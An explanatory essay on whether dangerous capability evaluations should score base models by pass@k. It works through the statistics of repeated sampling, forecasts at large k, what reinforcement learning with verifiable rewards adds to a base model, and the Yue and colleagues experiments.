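# Should dangerous capability evaluations score base models at pass@k?

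## The question and the terms it depends on

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone cause serious harm, or could cause it on its own. Evaluators give the model tasks that stand in for parts of a harmful project, such as breaking into a practice computer network or finding the fault in a virology protocol, and record how often it succeeds. Many report the success rate for a single attempt. Some research on how developers train language models suggests instead testing the model at an earlier stage of its training, letting it try each task many times, and counting the tasks it solves at least once. The choice of measure affects which models appear dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

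Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, distinguished dangerous capability evaluations from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully. A capability evaluation leaves that tendency aside. Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, supposing that a user misused it or that the model itself pursued harmful ends. They wanted the results to inform decisions about whether to begin or continue a training run, whether and how to release the model, what to tell outsiders, and how closely to guard the model's weights. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Whoever has a copy of them can run the model and train it further.)

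### From test results to safeguards

Developers connect results to these decisions through capability thresholds, which describe levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires safeguards before release at one level and also during development at a higher level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve company policies. The policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks have also been a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

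A cyber threshold might describe a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems with no human involved. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after preliminary tests of Astra, a model still in development, the company could not rule out that level of ability. While testing continued, it tightened security and paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet the stricter requirements.

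A biology threshold might be that a model can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report released with the model in 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes such a threshold. The company applied the corresponding safeguards anyway, including real-time automatic filters and controls against theft of the model's weights.

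Both companies acted on what their tests could not rule out, so the scoring method matters. A success shows that a model has an ability, but a model may fail only because the evaluators did not draw the ability out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations therefore give lower bounds on ability, never upper bounds. They cited tests of GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, on a set of software flaws. It exploited 5% of them in the original test. After other researchers built better tools around it, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly states that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

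Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance. It includes prompting, tools, repeated attempts and further training. In the GPT-4 Turbo case, repeated attempts added less than the tools did.

### The versions of a model

A language model goes through several stages before public release, and evaluators could in principle test it at any of them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. In pretraining, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This produces the base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or it may produce unstructured text, because developers have not yet trained it to treat a question as a request.

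Next, in post-training, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good responses to teach it to follow instructions, and reward it for answers that people prefer. They also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. A verifier, an automatic check such as a set of tests for a program, gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and training then makes the rewarded kind of attempt more likely. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Developers typically alternate between these techniques and testing until they have the model they want, rather than following a fixed order.

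The argument about base models involves three versions of a model: the base model, the helpful-only model and the released model. The helpful-only model has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The released model has had all of its training, and the developer may add filters that are separate from the weights. For example, Anthropic released the same weights as Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5.1, with some filters relaxed, for vetted users.

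Evaluators do not simply test the models they release, mainly because those models refuse some requests. For several of its biology tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot because refusals lowered the scores, and even that version occasionally refused. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, treats knowledge, resistance to misuse and the harmfulness of answers as separate quantities. A model may have hazardous knowledge but refuse to share it. It may also refuse most requests and still produce usable harmful content on the few it answers, in which case a high refusal rate understates the risk.

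A base model has had no refusal training, which is one reason to test it. Shevlane and colleagues recommended testing throughout development, partly because tests at the end may reveal little about the base model, especially after safety training. But a base model has also not been trained to follow instructions or use tools. When it fails a task that requires running commands on a network for an hour, the evaluator cannot easily tell whether it lacks the ability or is failing to behave like an assistant.

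### What pass@k measures

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p each time it tries, and suppose the attempts are independent, so that each starts afresh and learns nothing from the others. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The number k is the sampling budget, and pass@1 is p. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, a hundred attempts all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so pass@100 is about 63%. A single-attempt test would score this model at 1%, and an evaluator who tried the task a handful of times would most likely see no successes.

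Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, took pass@k over from research on code generation and used it to mark a model's capability boundary, meaning the set of tasks it solves at least once within a stated budget. The budget has to be part of the definition. As they pointed out, with an astronomically large k even words drawn at random would eventually form a correct solution, so a claim that a model "can" do something at an unlimited number of attempts is empty. The check has to be sound as well. In mathematics a model can reason wrongly and still land on the right number, and the more often it tries the more often this happens, whereas a program that passes a full set of tests has almost certainly not done so by luck. (Evaluators never know p exactly and have to estimate pass@k from a finite number of samples.)

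Refusals make a pass@k score hard to interpret. A released model that refuses 99 requests in 100, at random, and solves the task whenever it answers has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@100 of 63%. A helpful-only model that always tries but succeeds only 1% of the time gets the same scores. The refusing model can do the task reliably and fails only when it refuses, so a pass@k figure means little unless the evaluator states which version of the model produced it.

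### The argument for scoring base models

With these terms in place, the case for scoring base models at pass@k runs as follows.

1. RLVR only reweights what the base model already samples. It makes successful solutions more frequent but adds no new ones.
2. The base model's pass@k, at a large enough k, therefore bounds what training can bring out.
3. Attackers can make many attempts.
4. Attackers can recognise a success when they get one.
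5. So single-attempt scores understate the risk.

The first two premises come from Yue and colleagues, who found that base models overtook their RLVR-trained versions once both had enough attempts, and who treated the base model as an upper bound. They studied mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, so applying the result to hazardous tasks is an inference that needs support from elsewhere.

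Researchers test premise 1 by running a base model and its trained descendant on the same tasks over a range of budgets and looking for tasks that only one of them solves. The premise would be doubtful if trained models regularly solved tasks on which the base model failed at every feasible k. It also covers only RLVR, and developers train their models in other ways too. Yue and colleagues themselves found that distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can introduce reasoning patterns that the base model lacked.

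Premise 2 follows less easily from premise 1 than it seems to. Suppose a base model produces a working solution once in a million attempts. At k = 1,000, its chance of at least one success is about 0.1%, so an evaluator would almost certainly report that the task lies outside the model's boundary. If training later made that solution common, it would only have reweighted what was already there, as premise 1 requires, but the capability would not have shown up in the base model's score. Fine-tuning studies test most directly how often this happens, because they train a model on the task and show whether it then succeeds where repeated sampling had failed.

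The relevant evidence for premise 3 is hazard evaluations repeated at several budgets, the price of an attempt, and the chance that a failed attempt gives the attacker away. The premise fits cyberattacks best. OpenAI warned in December 2025 that models able to work longer on their own were making brute-force attacks possible, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Premise 4 depends on the verifier available to the attacker. Software is again the easy case, because an exploit either opens the system or does not. An attacker who cannot tell good outputs from bad gains nothing by generating more of them. If one output in a hundred works and he picks one at random, his chance of success is still 1%.

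Both premises are harder to satisfy in biology. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, contrasts the digital setting of cyberattacks with the materials, laboratory work and repeated validation that biological projects demand. In one of its examples, which is almost a physical version of pass@k, researchers used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked, or about 5% of those tested. Making many attempts did succeed, but the team consisted of experts with specially trained models who filtered the candidates by computer first and then tested them in a laboratory. A novice with a chatbot could generate the thousands of candidates but would be stuck at the next step.

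Premises 1 and 2 concern the base model, but premises 3 and 4 concern whatever model an attacker can use, which is normally the released one. An attacker can sample a base model only if the developer publishes it or someone steals it. In most cases, then, the base model's pass@k forecasts what further training could produce and does not describe an attack anyone could carry out. The conclusion that single-attempt scores understate risk could be correct for released models even if premise 1 were false.

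### Three separate questions

Discussions of pass@k often fail to separate which version of the model to test, how many attempts to allow, and what score should trigger safeguards. Reporting standards already separate them. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied a checklist called STREAM to three developers' reports on chemical and biological tests. The checklist has separate items for the exact model version, the number of runs, whether a score is a mean or a maximum, and the results that would count for or against a dangerous capability. None of the three reports fully described elicitation or stated concrete conditions under which the developer would have withdrawn its conclusion.

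Which version of a model to evaluate depends on the threat. For misuse through a public service, the natural version to test is the released model, or its helpful-only counterpart if some users are expected to get past the refusals. The base model becomes more relevant if the developer plans to publish its weights, fears their theft, or wants early warning of what later training might produce. Even then, an evaluator could fine-tune the base model and test the result once per task instead of using a large k.

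The number of attempts to allow depends on how many an attacker has the resources to make and can check. Someone can accept a hundred attempts at a cyber task because real attackers would make at least that many, and still object to testing the base model because real attackers would use a model that follows instructions and handles tools. Barnett and Thiergart's GPT-4 Turbo example supports repeated attempts for the same reason, but is irrelevant to whether evaluations should test base models.

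The trigger has to fit the other two choices. Scores do not carry over from one test design to another. Reed and colleagues noted that two OpenAI models, o1 and o3, scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one correct option, but 35% and 44% on a harder form that asked for all the correct options. Changing the number of attempts also changes scores. If a developer set its trigger at 50% on a single attempt and then switched to pass@100 without adjusting the figure, a task that the model solves in only 0.7% of single attempts would reach it. Few triggers are that explicit for now. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines its thresholds mostly by what a model would enable people to do, and says that the company cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed them.

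## What the mathematics of repeated sampling can establish

Evaluators never observe p, the single-attempt success rate, so they have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. This is fairly easy when k is smaller than that number. In dangerous capability evaluations, they often need to estimate pass@k for a larger k, because attackers may make far more attempts than testers do.

### Estimating pass@k from the attempts made

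The standard estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's early programming model Codex. Suppose an evaluator makes n attempts at a task, c of them succeed, and k is no larger than n. The estimate of pass@k is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, would all be failures. With 10 attempts and 2 successes, there are 56 ways to pick five of the eight failures and 252 ways to pick any five attempts. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

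Chen and colleagues showed that putting the observed success rate directly into the formula for pass@k gives a biased estimate. For an observed rate of 0.2, this shortcut gives a pass@5 of 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.67. If p really is 0.2, that is the true pass@5, but over many repetitions of the ten-attempt test the shortcut averages only 0.59, because an unlucky run lowers the result more than a lucky run raises it. Chen and colleagues' estimator averages 0.67, although any one test can still land well above or below that.

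The scatter is worst when k is close to n. If an evaluator makes 100 attempts and estimates pass@100 from them, the estimate for a single task is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. Making 1,000 attempts reduces the scatter, but for a task with p = 1%, where the true pass@100 is 63%, the estimate would still fall between about 41% and 82% in most tests. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts at each of 164 programming problems and reported pass@k only up to k = 100. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100.

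The quantity p also depends on the test conditions, including the prompt, the length limit and the scoring. Temperature, the setting that controls how random each choice of word is, matters especially for repeated sampling. Chen and colleagues found that for one of their models a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 but 0.8 gave the best pass@100, since varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. An evaluator who reuses the settings of a single-attempt test may therefore underestimate pass@k at large k.

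The estimate also depends on the verifier. If the verifier wrongly accepts one bad attempt in a thousand, a model with no ability will appear to have a pass@1,000 of 63%. Other people may also lack the verifier that the evaluator has. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and checked its answers against the answer key. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. They then tried to pick the right answer without the key, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers. The largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems.

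### What a run of failures rules out

Many hazardous tasks produce no successes at all in testing. The estimator then returns zero for every k up to n, which is easy to misread as proof of inability. A better summary is the largest p that the failures leave plausible. Setting the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5% gives the usual 95% upper limit on p:

upper limit on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

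For large n this is close to 3/n. Putting the limit into the formula for pass@k gives

upper limit on pass@k = 1 − 0.05^(k/n)

so the limit depends only on the ratio of k to n.

| Attempts, all failures | Upper limit on pass@1 | Upper limit on pass@100 | Upper limit on pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% | 95% |
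| 8,192 | 0.037% | 3.6% | 31% |

Ten failures in ten attempts are thus compatible with near-certainty of at least one success in a hundred. Even a hundred failures barely constrain pass@100, for which the upper limit is still 95%. To show with 95% confidence that pass@100 is below 5%, an evaluator would need about 5,800 failures in a row. The row for 8,192 attempts matches a worked example in *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a study of what RLVR adds to a base model.

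These are upper limits, so the true figure may be far lower or exactly zero. They also apply to only one task at a time. An evaluator who tries a hundred tasks ten times each, all with p at 26%, should expect about five of them to have no successes just by chance.

In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) give an example of how often such failures mislead. They trained a small model on 1,023 mathematics problems in five runs and identified 218 hard problems that had earned no reward in at least one run. When they later sampled the model 128 times on each of these problems, it solved 116 at least once.

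Because of this kind of luck, the capability boundary moves when an evaluator repeats a test. A task with p = 1/k falls inside the boundary in about 63% of tests with k attempts. Chakma and colleagues measured a similar instability in lists of hard problems, defined as those the model solves at most 10% of the time. They drew up the list twice from the same model, with 32 fresh attempts per problem each time. The overlap, meaning the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 0.80. They estimated that it would be 0.63 with 8 attempts per problem and that reaching 0.90 would take about 242. These numbers depend on how many problems lie near the cut-off, but evaluators comparing two models task by task need to allow for this much movement before crediting either with a new ability.

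### Why benchmark averages rise slowly

Evaluators usually report an average over many tasks, and averages behave differently from single tasks. Brown and colleagues sampled a range of models up to 10,000 times per problem. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems in one attempt and 7.1% in 10,000. Pythia-160M, a much smaller base model, improved from 0.27% to 57% on mathematics problems. For several models, each tenfold increase in attempts added roughly the same number of percentage points across a wide range of attempt counts. However, none of the eight Pythia models solved any competitive programming problem in 10,000 attempts.

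On any one task, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially, shrinking by the same factor with each new attempt. With p = 10%, it is 39% after 9 attempts and about 0.003% after 99. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this pattern on individual mathematics problems and on individual harmful requests that models were repeatedly prompted to answer. However, the average failure rate over all the problems fell much more slowly, following a power law for most models, which means that each tenfold increase in k divided the failure rate by the same number.

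Their explanation is that a benchmark mixes tasks with very different values of p, the model's chance of solving a task in one attempt. After k attempts, the model has solved most tasks with p well above 1/k, and nearly all the remaining failures come from tasks with p around 1/k or below. The average failure rate then falls only as fast as the model solves those harder tasks. If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99.

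Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version. If the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), the average failure rate falls as k^(−b), and under mild conditions the converse also holds. A smaller b means a larger share of very hard tasks and a slower decline. The rule also explains why the failure rate fell faster than any power law when Llama 3 8B Instruct was sampled for harmful answers. Every request in the set worked within the budget, so no tail of very hard ones remained.

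The shape of an average pass@k curve therefore depends partly on which tasks the benchmark's designers chose. The average can also make success on a particular dangerous task seem to rise more gradually with k than it does. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving that task on each attempt has a pass@k of about 10% at 100 attempts, 63% at 1,000 and 95% at 3,000. This steeper curve is the relevant one for an attacker who cares only about that task.

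### Forecasting beyond the attempts made

Sampling every task thousands of times is expensive, especially when each attempt takes an agent hours, so several researchers have tried to forecast pass@k at large k from small samples. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that the obvious method works badly. It plots average pass@k against k on logarithmic axes, fits a straight line and extends it. The points are not independent because they all come from the same attempts, some are much noisier than others, and the pattern at small k may not hold at large k. In their tests, the extended lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

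They instead modelled how p varies from task to task, assuming that its values follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a given p, the number of successes in a fixed number of attempts follows the binomial distribution, as with flips of a biased coin. The evaluator finds the α and β that make the observed success counts most likely, then averages 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution.

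Pass@k depends heavily on how p is spread across tasks. For example, with α = 1 and β = 9, the average p is 10% and the forecast failure rate after k attempts is 9/(9 + k), so the model would still fail on 9% of tasks after 91 attempts. If every task had p = 10%, pass@1 would be the same, but almost no tasks would remain unsolved after 91 attempts.

Kazdan and colleagues also directed each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, because the hard tasks determine pass@k when k is large. They tested the method on existing sets of 10,000 attempts per problem, covering mathematics, programming and harmful requests. With at most about 10,000 attempts in total across 100 to 200 problems, their method predicted the measured values more closely than earlier methods did.

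Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model in public use receives many different requests, and the danger may come from the few that are most likely to produce harmful output. They called the probability that a request produces a given harmful output its elicitation probability. Many requests with low elicitation probabilities can still add up to a large risk. If 100,000 requests each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing the output, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

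Researchers have used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, to forecast the most effective request among many. They gave each request a score, −ln(−ln p), where p is its elicitation probability. They assumed that among the most effective requests this score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

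The main experiments used up to 100,000 generated requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and tested two released Claude models and the base models behind them. When samples of 100 to 1,000 requests were used to forecast the highest probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution of scores.

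Much of this accuracy depends on calculating probabilities directly instead of estimating them from samples. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, so a researcher who specifies an exact sentence can work out its probability without waiting for the model to produce it. Jones and colleagues could therefore measure probabilities far too small to show up in a few hundred attempts. The drawback is that one sentence has to represent every useful answer, and the same instructions in different words do not count. In a smaller test, they sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. The forecasts were still useful there, and were right 75% of the time about whether the best request would work in more than half of attempts.

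Jones and colleagues' method also assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones. They acknowledged that attackers who adjust their requests in response to the model's answers would break that assumption.

### Why n attempts do not settle a larger k

All these forecasts depend on an assumption about tasks or requests in a range that the evaluator has barely observed. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, September 2026) proves that, for pass@k, data of this kind cannot generally replace that assumption. If an evaluator makes n attempts at each task, the results determine the average pass@k for k up to n, but generally not for larger k, even with an unlimited number of tasks.

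One attempt per task (n = 1) cannot determine pass@100, however many tasks there are. Suppose a model attempts a million tasks once each and succeeds on 10% of them. It might have a 10% chance on every task, which would make its pass@100 almost 100%, or it might always solve a tenth of the tasks and never solve the others, which would make its pass@100 10%. A second attempt at each task would distinguish these possibilities, because the model would repeat about 10% of its successes in the first case and all of them in the second.

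Increasing n reduces the ambiguity but usually doesn't eliminate it. The counts of successes determine the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n, while pass@k depends on the averages up to p^k. Singh and Singh constructed two collections of tasks that give identical results at 64 attempts per task, although the failure rate eventually falls exponentially in one and only as 1/(k + 1) in the other.

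To see how much this matters in practice, they used the attempts that Brown and colleagues had published, 10,000 for each of 128 mathematics problems. Even with an unlimited supply of similar problems, an evaluator who made 16 attempts at each could only place Llama-3-8B-Instruct's failure rate at k = 1,000 between 0.0009 and 0.168, which means a pass@1,000 between 83% and 99.9%. The failure rate in the full data was 0.067.

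At 64 attempts per problem, the range narrowed to between 0.066 and 0.068. So the theorem does not rule out useful forecasts, and moderately increasing the number of attempts per problem can help more than adding any number of tasks. But the range for a given number of attempts varies greatly between benchmarks, and calculating it requires knowing the distribution of results exactly. With a realistic 128 problems and 16 attempts each, a deliberately cautious interval that makes no assumption about the distribution typically ran from almost zero to 0.42. Dangerous capability evaluations often have fewer than 128 tasks, and their designers choose the tasks rather than draw them at random from a larger population.

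Singh and Singh also checked the beta-binomial method on the same data. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics, it forecast a failure rate of 0.087 at k = 1,000, against an estimate of 0.066 from the full data, close enough for many purposes. For the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct on a set of easier school problems, it forecast about one failure in 100,000, but the full data implied about two in 1,000. One hard problem caused nearly all of the remaining failures. The model solved it 13 times in 10,000 attempts and solved every other problem more than 20% of the time, so a smooth curve fitted to the whole set missed it.

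On a hazard benchmark with many easy steps and one real obstacle, the same error would make a model look much more capable at large k than it is. Singh and Singh recommend that evaluators separately report direct estimates, the range the data allow, and model-based forecasts.

The theorem concerns averages over a population of tasks. If an evaluator can keep sampling a single task, more attempts narrow the estimate of its p, and the formula then gives pass@k for any k, provided the attempts are independent. But as noted earlier, when p is very small, a feasible number of attempts may yield no successes.

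### What reweighting does to a rare success

The argument for base models requires both a forecast about a fixed model and a link between the base model's success rate and how training could change that rate. The first premise, that RLVR only reweights what the base model already samples, can be stated exactly.

Take one task. Let c be the probability that the base model solves it and s the probability that the trained model does. Suppose the developer rewards success but also charges a penalty for moving away from the base model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The developer then maximises

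s − (1/β) × KL

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. For any target s, the cheapest way to reach it is to scale up all the correct answers by one factor and scale down all the incorrect ones by another, leaving the proportions within each group alone. The divergence is then

KL = s ln(s/c) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − c))

Setting the derivative of the whole expression with respect to s to zero gives

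s/(1 − s) = e^β × c/(1 − c)

The odds of success, s/(1 − s), are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Training therefore multiplies the odds by a constant, e^β, whatever their starting value. Wu and colleagues derive the same result. The table uses e^β = 100.

| Base model's success rate | Success rate after reweighting | Base model's pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | over 99.99% |
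| 1% | 50% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The same training that raises a 1% success rate to 50% raises a one-in-a-million success rate only to one in ten thousand. Starting rates this low are common in long tasks. A model with a 50% chance of completing each step of a twenty-step task completes the whole task about once in a million attempts.

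The last two columns are related. If training multiplies the odds of success by a whole number F, the trained model's single-attempt success rate cannot exceed the base model's pass@F. (For a base success rate c, the trained model fails with probability (1 − c)/(1 + (F − 1)c), which is at least (1 − c)^F.) This makes the second premise of the argument precise. A base model's pass@100 is an upper bound on its single-attempt success rate after pure reweighting by a factor of up to 100, but it gives no such bound for training that multiplies the odds by 10,000.

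The mathematics sets no upper limit on the factor. It grows as the penalty weakens, and with no penalty the ideal solution puts all the probability on correct answers, however rare they were. Some developers train without the penalty. A developer can also keep the penalty but start each round of training from the previous round's model, so that the factors multiply. Three rounds at a factor of 100 would raise a one-in-a-million success rate to 50%.

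In practice, sampling during training sets the limit. The calculation assumes that the developer knows which answers are correct, but RLVR can reward a correct answer only after the model has produced it. With eight attempts per pass at a problem, as in the experiments by Chakma and colleagues, a model would need about 125,000 passes on average to produce a solution that has a one-in-a-million chance on each attempt. Until then, the problem provides no direct training signal, and any improvement on it has to come from training on other problems.

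The formula treats each task separately, but a real model uses the same weights for every task, so training on one can raise or lower its success on another. Wu and colleagues point out that pure reweighting can never reduce pass@k on any task, at any k, because it never reduces the chance that a single attempt succeeds. When experiments find that a base model overtakes its trained version at large k, as Yue and colleagues did, the training must therefore have made some correct answers rarer, which pure reweighting cannot do.

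Training that only reweights a model's existing outputs can also appear to create a new ability. If it raises the chance of success per attempt from one in a million to one in 10,000, pass@10,000 rises from 1% to 63%. An evaluator comparing the two models at 10,000 samples per task would probably conclude that only the trained model can do the task. Finding tasks that only the trained model solves is therefore weak evidence against the first premise, unless the base model's sampling budget was large compared with the factor by which training could have raised the odds of success.

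### The support argument and its limit

Wu and colleagues give another reason to think that a base model bounds the models trained from it, one that does not depend on the size of the factor. A model's support on a task is the set of correct answers to which it gives a probability above zero. If the base model gives an answer zero probability, it will never produce that answer, so training will never reward it and the trained model will not produce it either. The trained model's support therefore lies inside the base model's, and the limit of its pass@k as k grows cannot exceed the base model's.

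This reasoning is valid, but its starting condition almost never holds for language models. A language model's final step, the softmax function, turns its scores into probabilities that are all greater than zero, so the model gives some probability to every string it can write. The base model's support therefore already contains every correct answer, and the claim that the trained model's support lies inside it doesn't rule any of them out.

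Sampling settings can reduce an answer's probability to exactly zero. In nucleus sampling, which Chen and colleagues used for all their tests, the software keeps only the most likely next words, up to a total probability of 95% in their case, and discards the rest. The model then can't produce an answer that requires a discarded word at any point, however many attempts the evaluator makes. As a result, pass@k can hit a ceiling that disappears when the evaluator changes the setting.

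To address the problem with the strict definition, Wu and colleagues replaced zero with a small cut-off, such as one in ten thousand, and counted an answer as within reach if its probability was above it. For hazard evaluations it makes more sense to apply the cut-off to the total probability of all correct answers to a task, because a model may have thousands of ways to write a working program, each very unlikely on its own. With a cut-off, reweighting can bring a task within reach, so the guarantee that training cannot expand the set of solvable tasks no longer holds. Wu and colleagues still showed that a small change to the base model adds little probability to very unlikely answers, unless the training deliberately explores them.

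Setting a success rate below which a model counts as unable to do a task amounts to setting a number of attempts. A model with a success rate of one in ten thousand has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts, and an evaluator would need about 30,000 failures in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than that. The claim that a base model "cannot" do a task therefore holds only for a stated number of attempts. It extends to a model trained from that base only if the number is large enough to account for how much training might raise the odds of success.

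## Experiments in which base models catch up when sampled many times

Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University ran the best-known test of whether RLVR only reweights what a base model already samples. They gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. Their paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and most later work on the question responds to it.

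### How the comparison worked

The base models tested on mathematics were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a mathematics-specialised version of the 7-billion-parameter model, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Other groups had trained these models by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning them on examples, so each trained model differed from its base model only in RLVR. The problems ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to the 2024 AIME, a hard American competition for school students.

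Most of this training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, the model makes a group of attempts, often eight. GRPO then makes an attempt more likely if it scored above the group's average and less likely if it scored below.

Yue and colleagues sampled both models at a temperature of 0.6, with nucleus sampling at 95% and up to 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. Both models received the same prompt, without the worked examples that researchers usually give a base model to show it the expected format. The researchers made 128 attempts per problem on most of the easier sets and 1,024 on the AIME.

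The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its trained counterpart at k = 128. On the AIME, two models trained with stronger recipes, Oat-Zero and DAPO, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models, but the base models still overtook them.

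Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in geometry problems with images. However, they started from models that had already been trained to follow instructions or, in one case, trained on a stronger model's outputs, because reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model tends to be unstable on such tasks. Those experiments therefore test what RLVR adds to a model that has already had some post-training, rather than to a base model.

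### What changes as training continues

For a controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics problems. They tested it on those problems, on 821 others from the collection, and on MATH500, a set of 500 easier competition problems. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Model | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
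|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On the training problems, pass@1 more than quadrupled while pass@256 fell by 2.9 points, a net loss of about 58 problems out of 2,000. On the held-out problems, pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, and most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps. After that, training mainly improved the model on problems it had already practised and somewhat reduced its coverage of others.

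The losses are small next to the gains, and they do not appear everywhere. On MATH500, the 150-step model beat the base model at 256 attempts by one point, or five problems. Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and models trained with three of them matched or slightly beat the base model on the held-out problems. Differences this small could easily change if the sampling were repeated. The data better support the claim that this training added almost nothing at 256 attempts than the claim that it always takes something away.

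Two remedies did not restore the lost coverage. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's helped a little, but the base model stayed ahead. Adding a weak KL penalty for moving away from the base model considerably lowered pass@128 and left pass@1 about the same, although such a penalty might be expected to protect rare answers. In a shorter run, larger groups of 32 attempts raised pass@128 slightly.

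### Whether the trained model's solutions were already there

Yue and colleagues compared which problems each model solved, since similar totals could hide different sets. On the 30 AIME problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. In their conference slides, they summarised the wider pattern as many problems that only the base model solves and very few that only the trained model solves.

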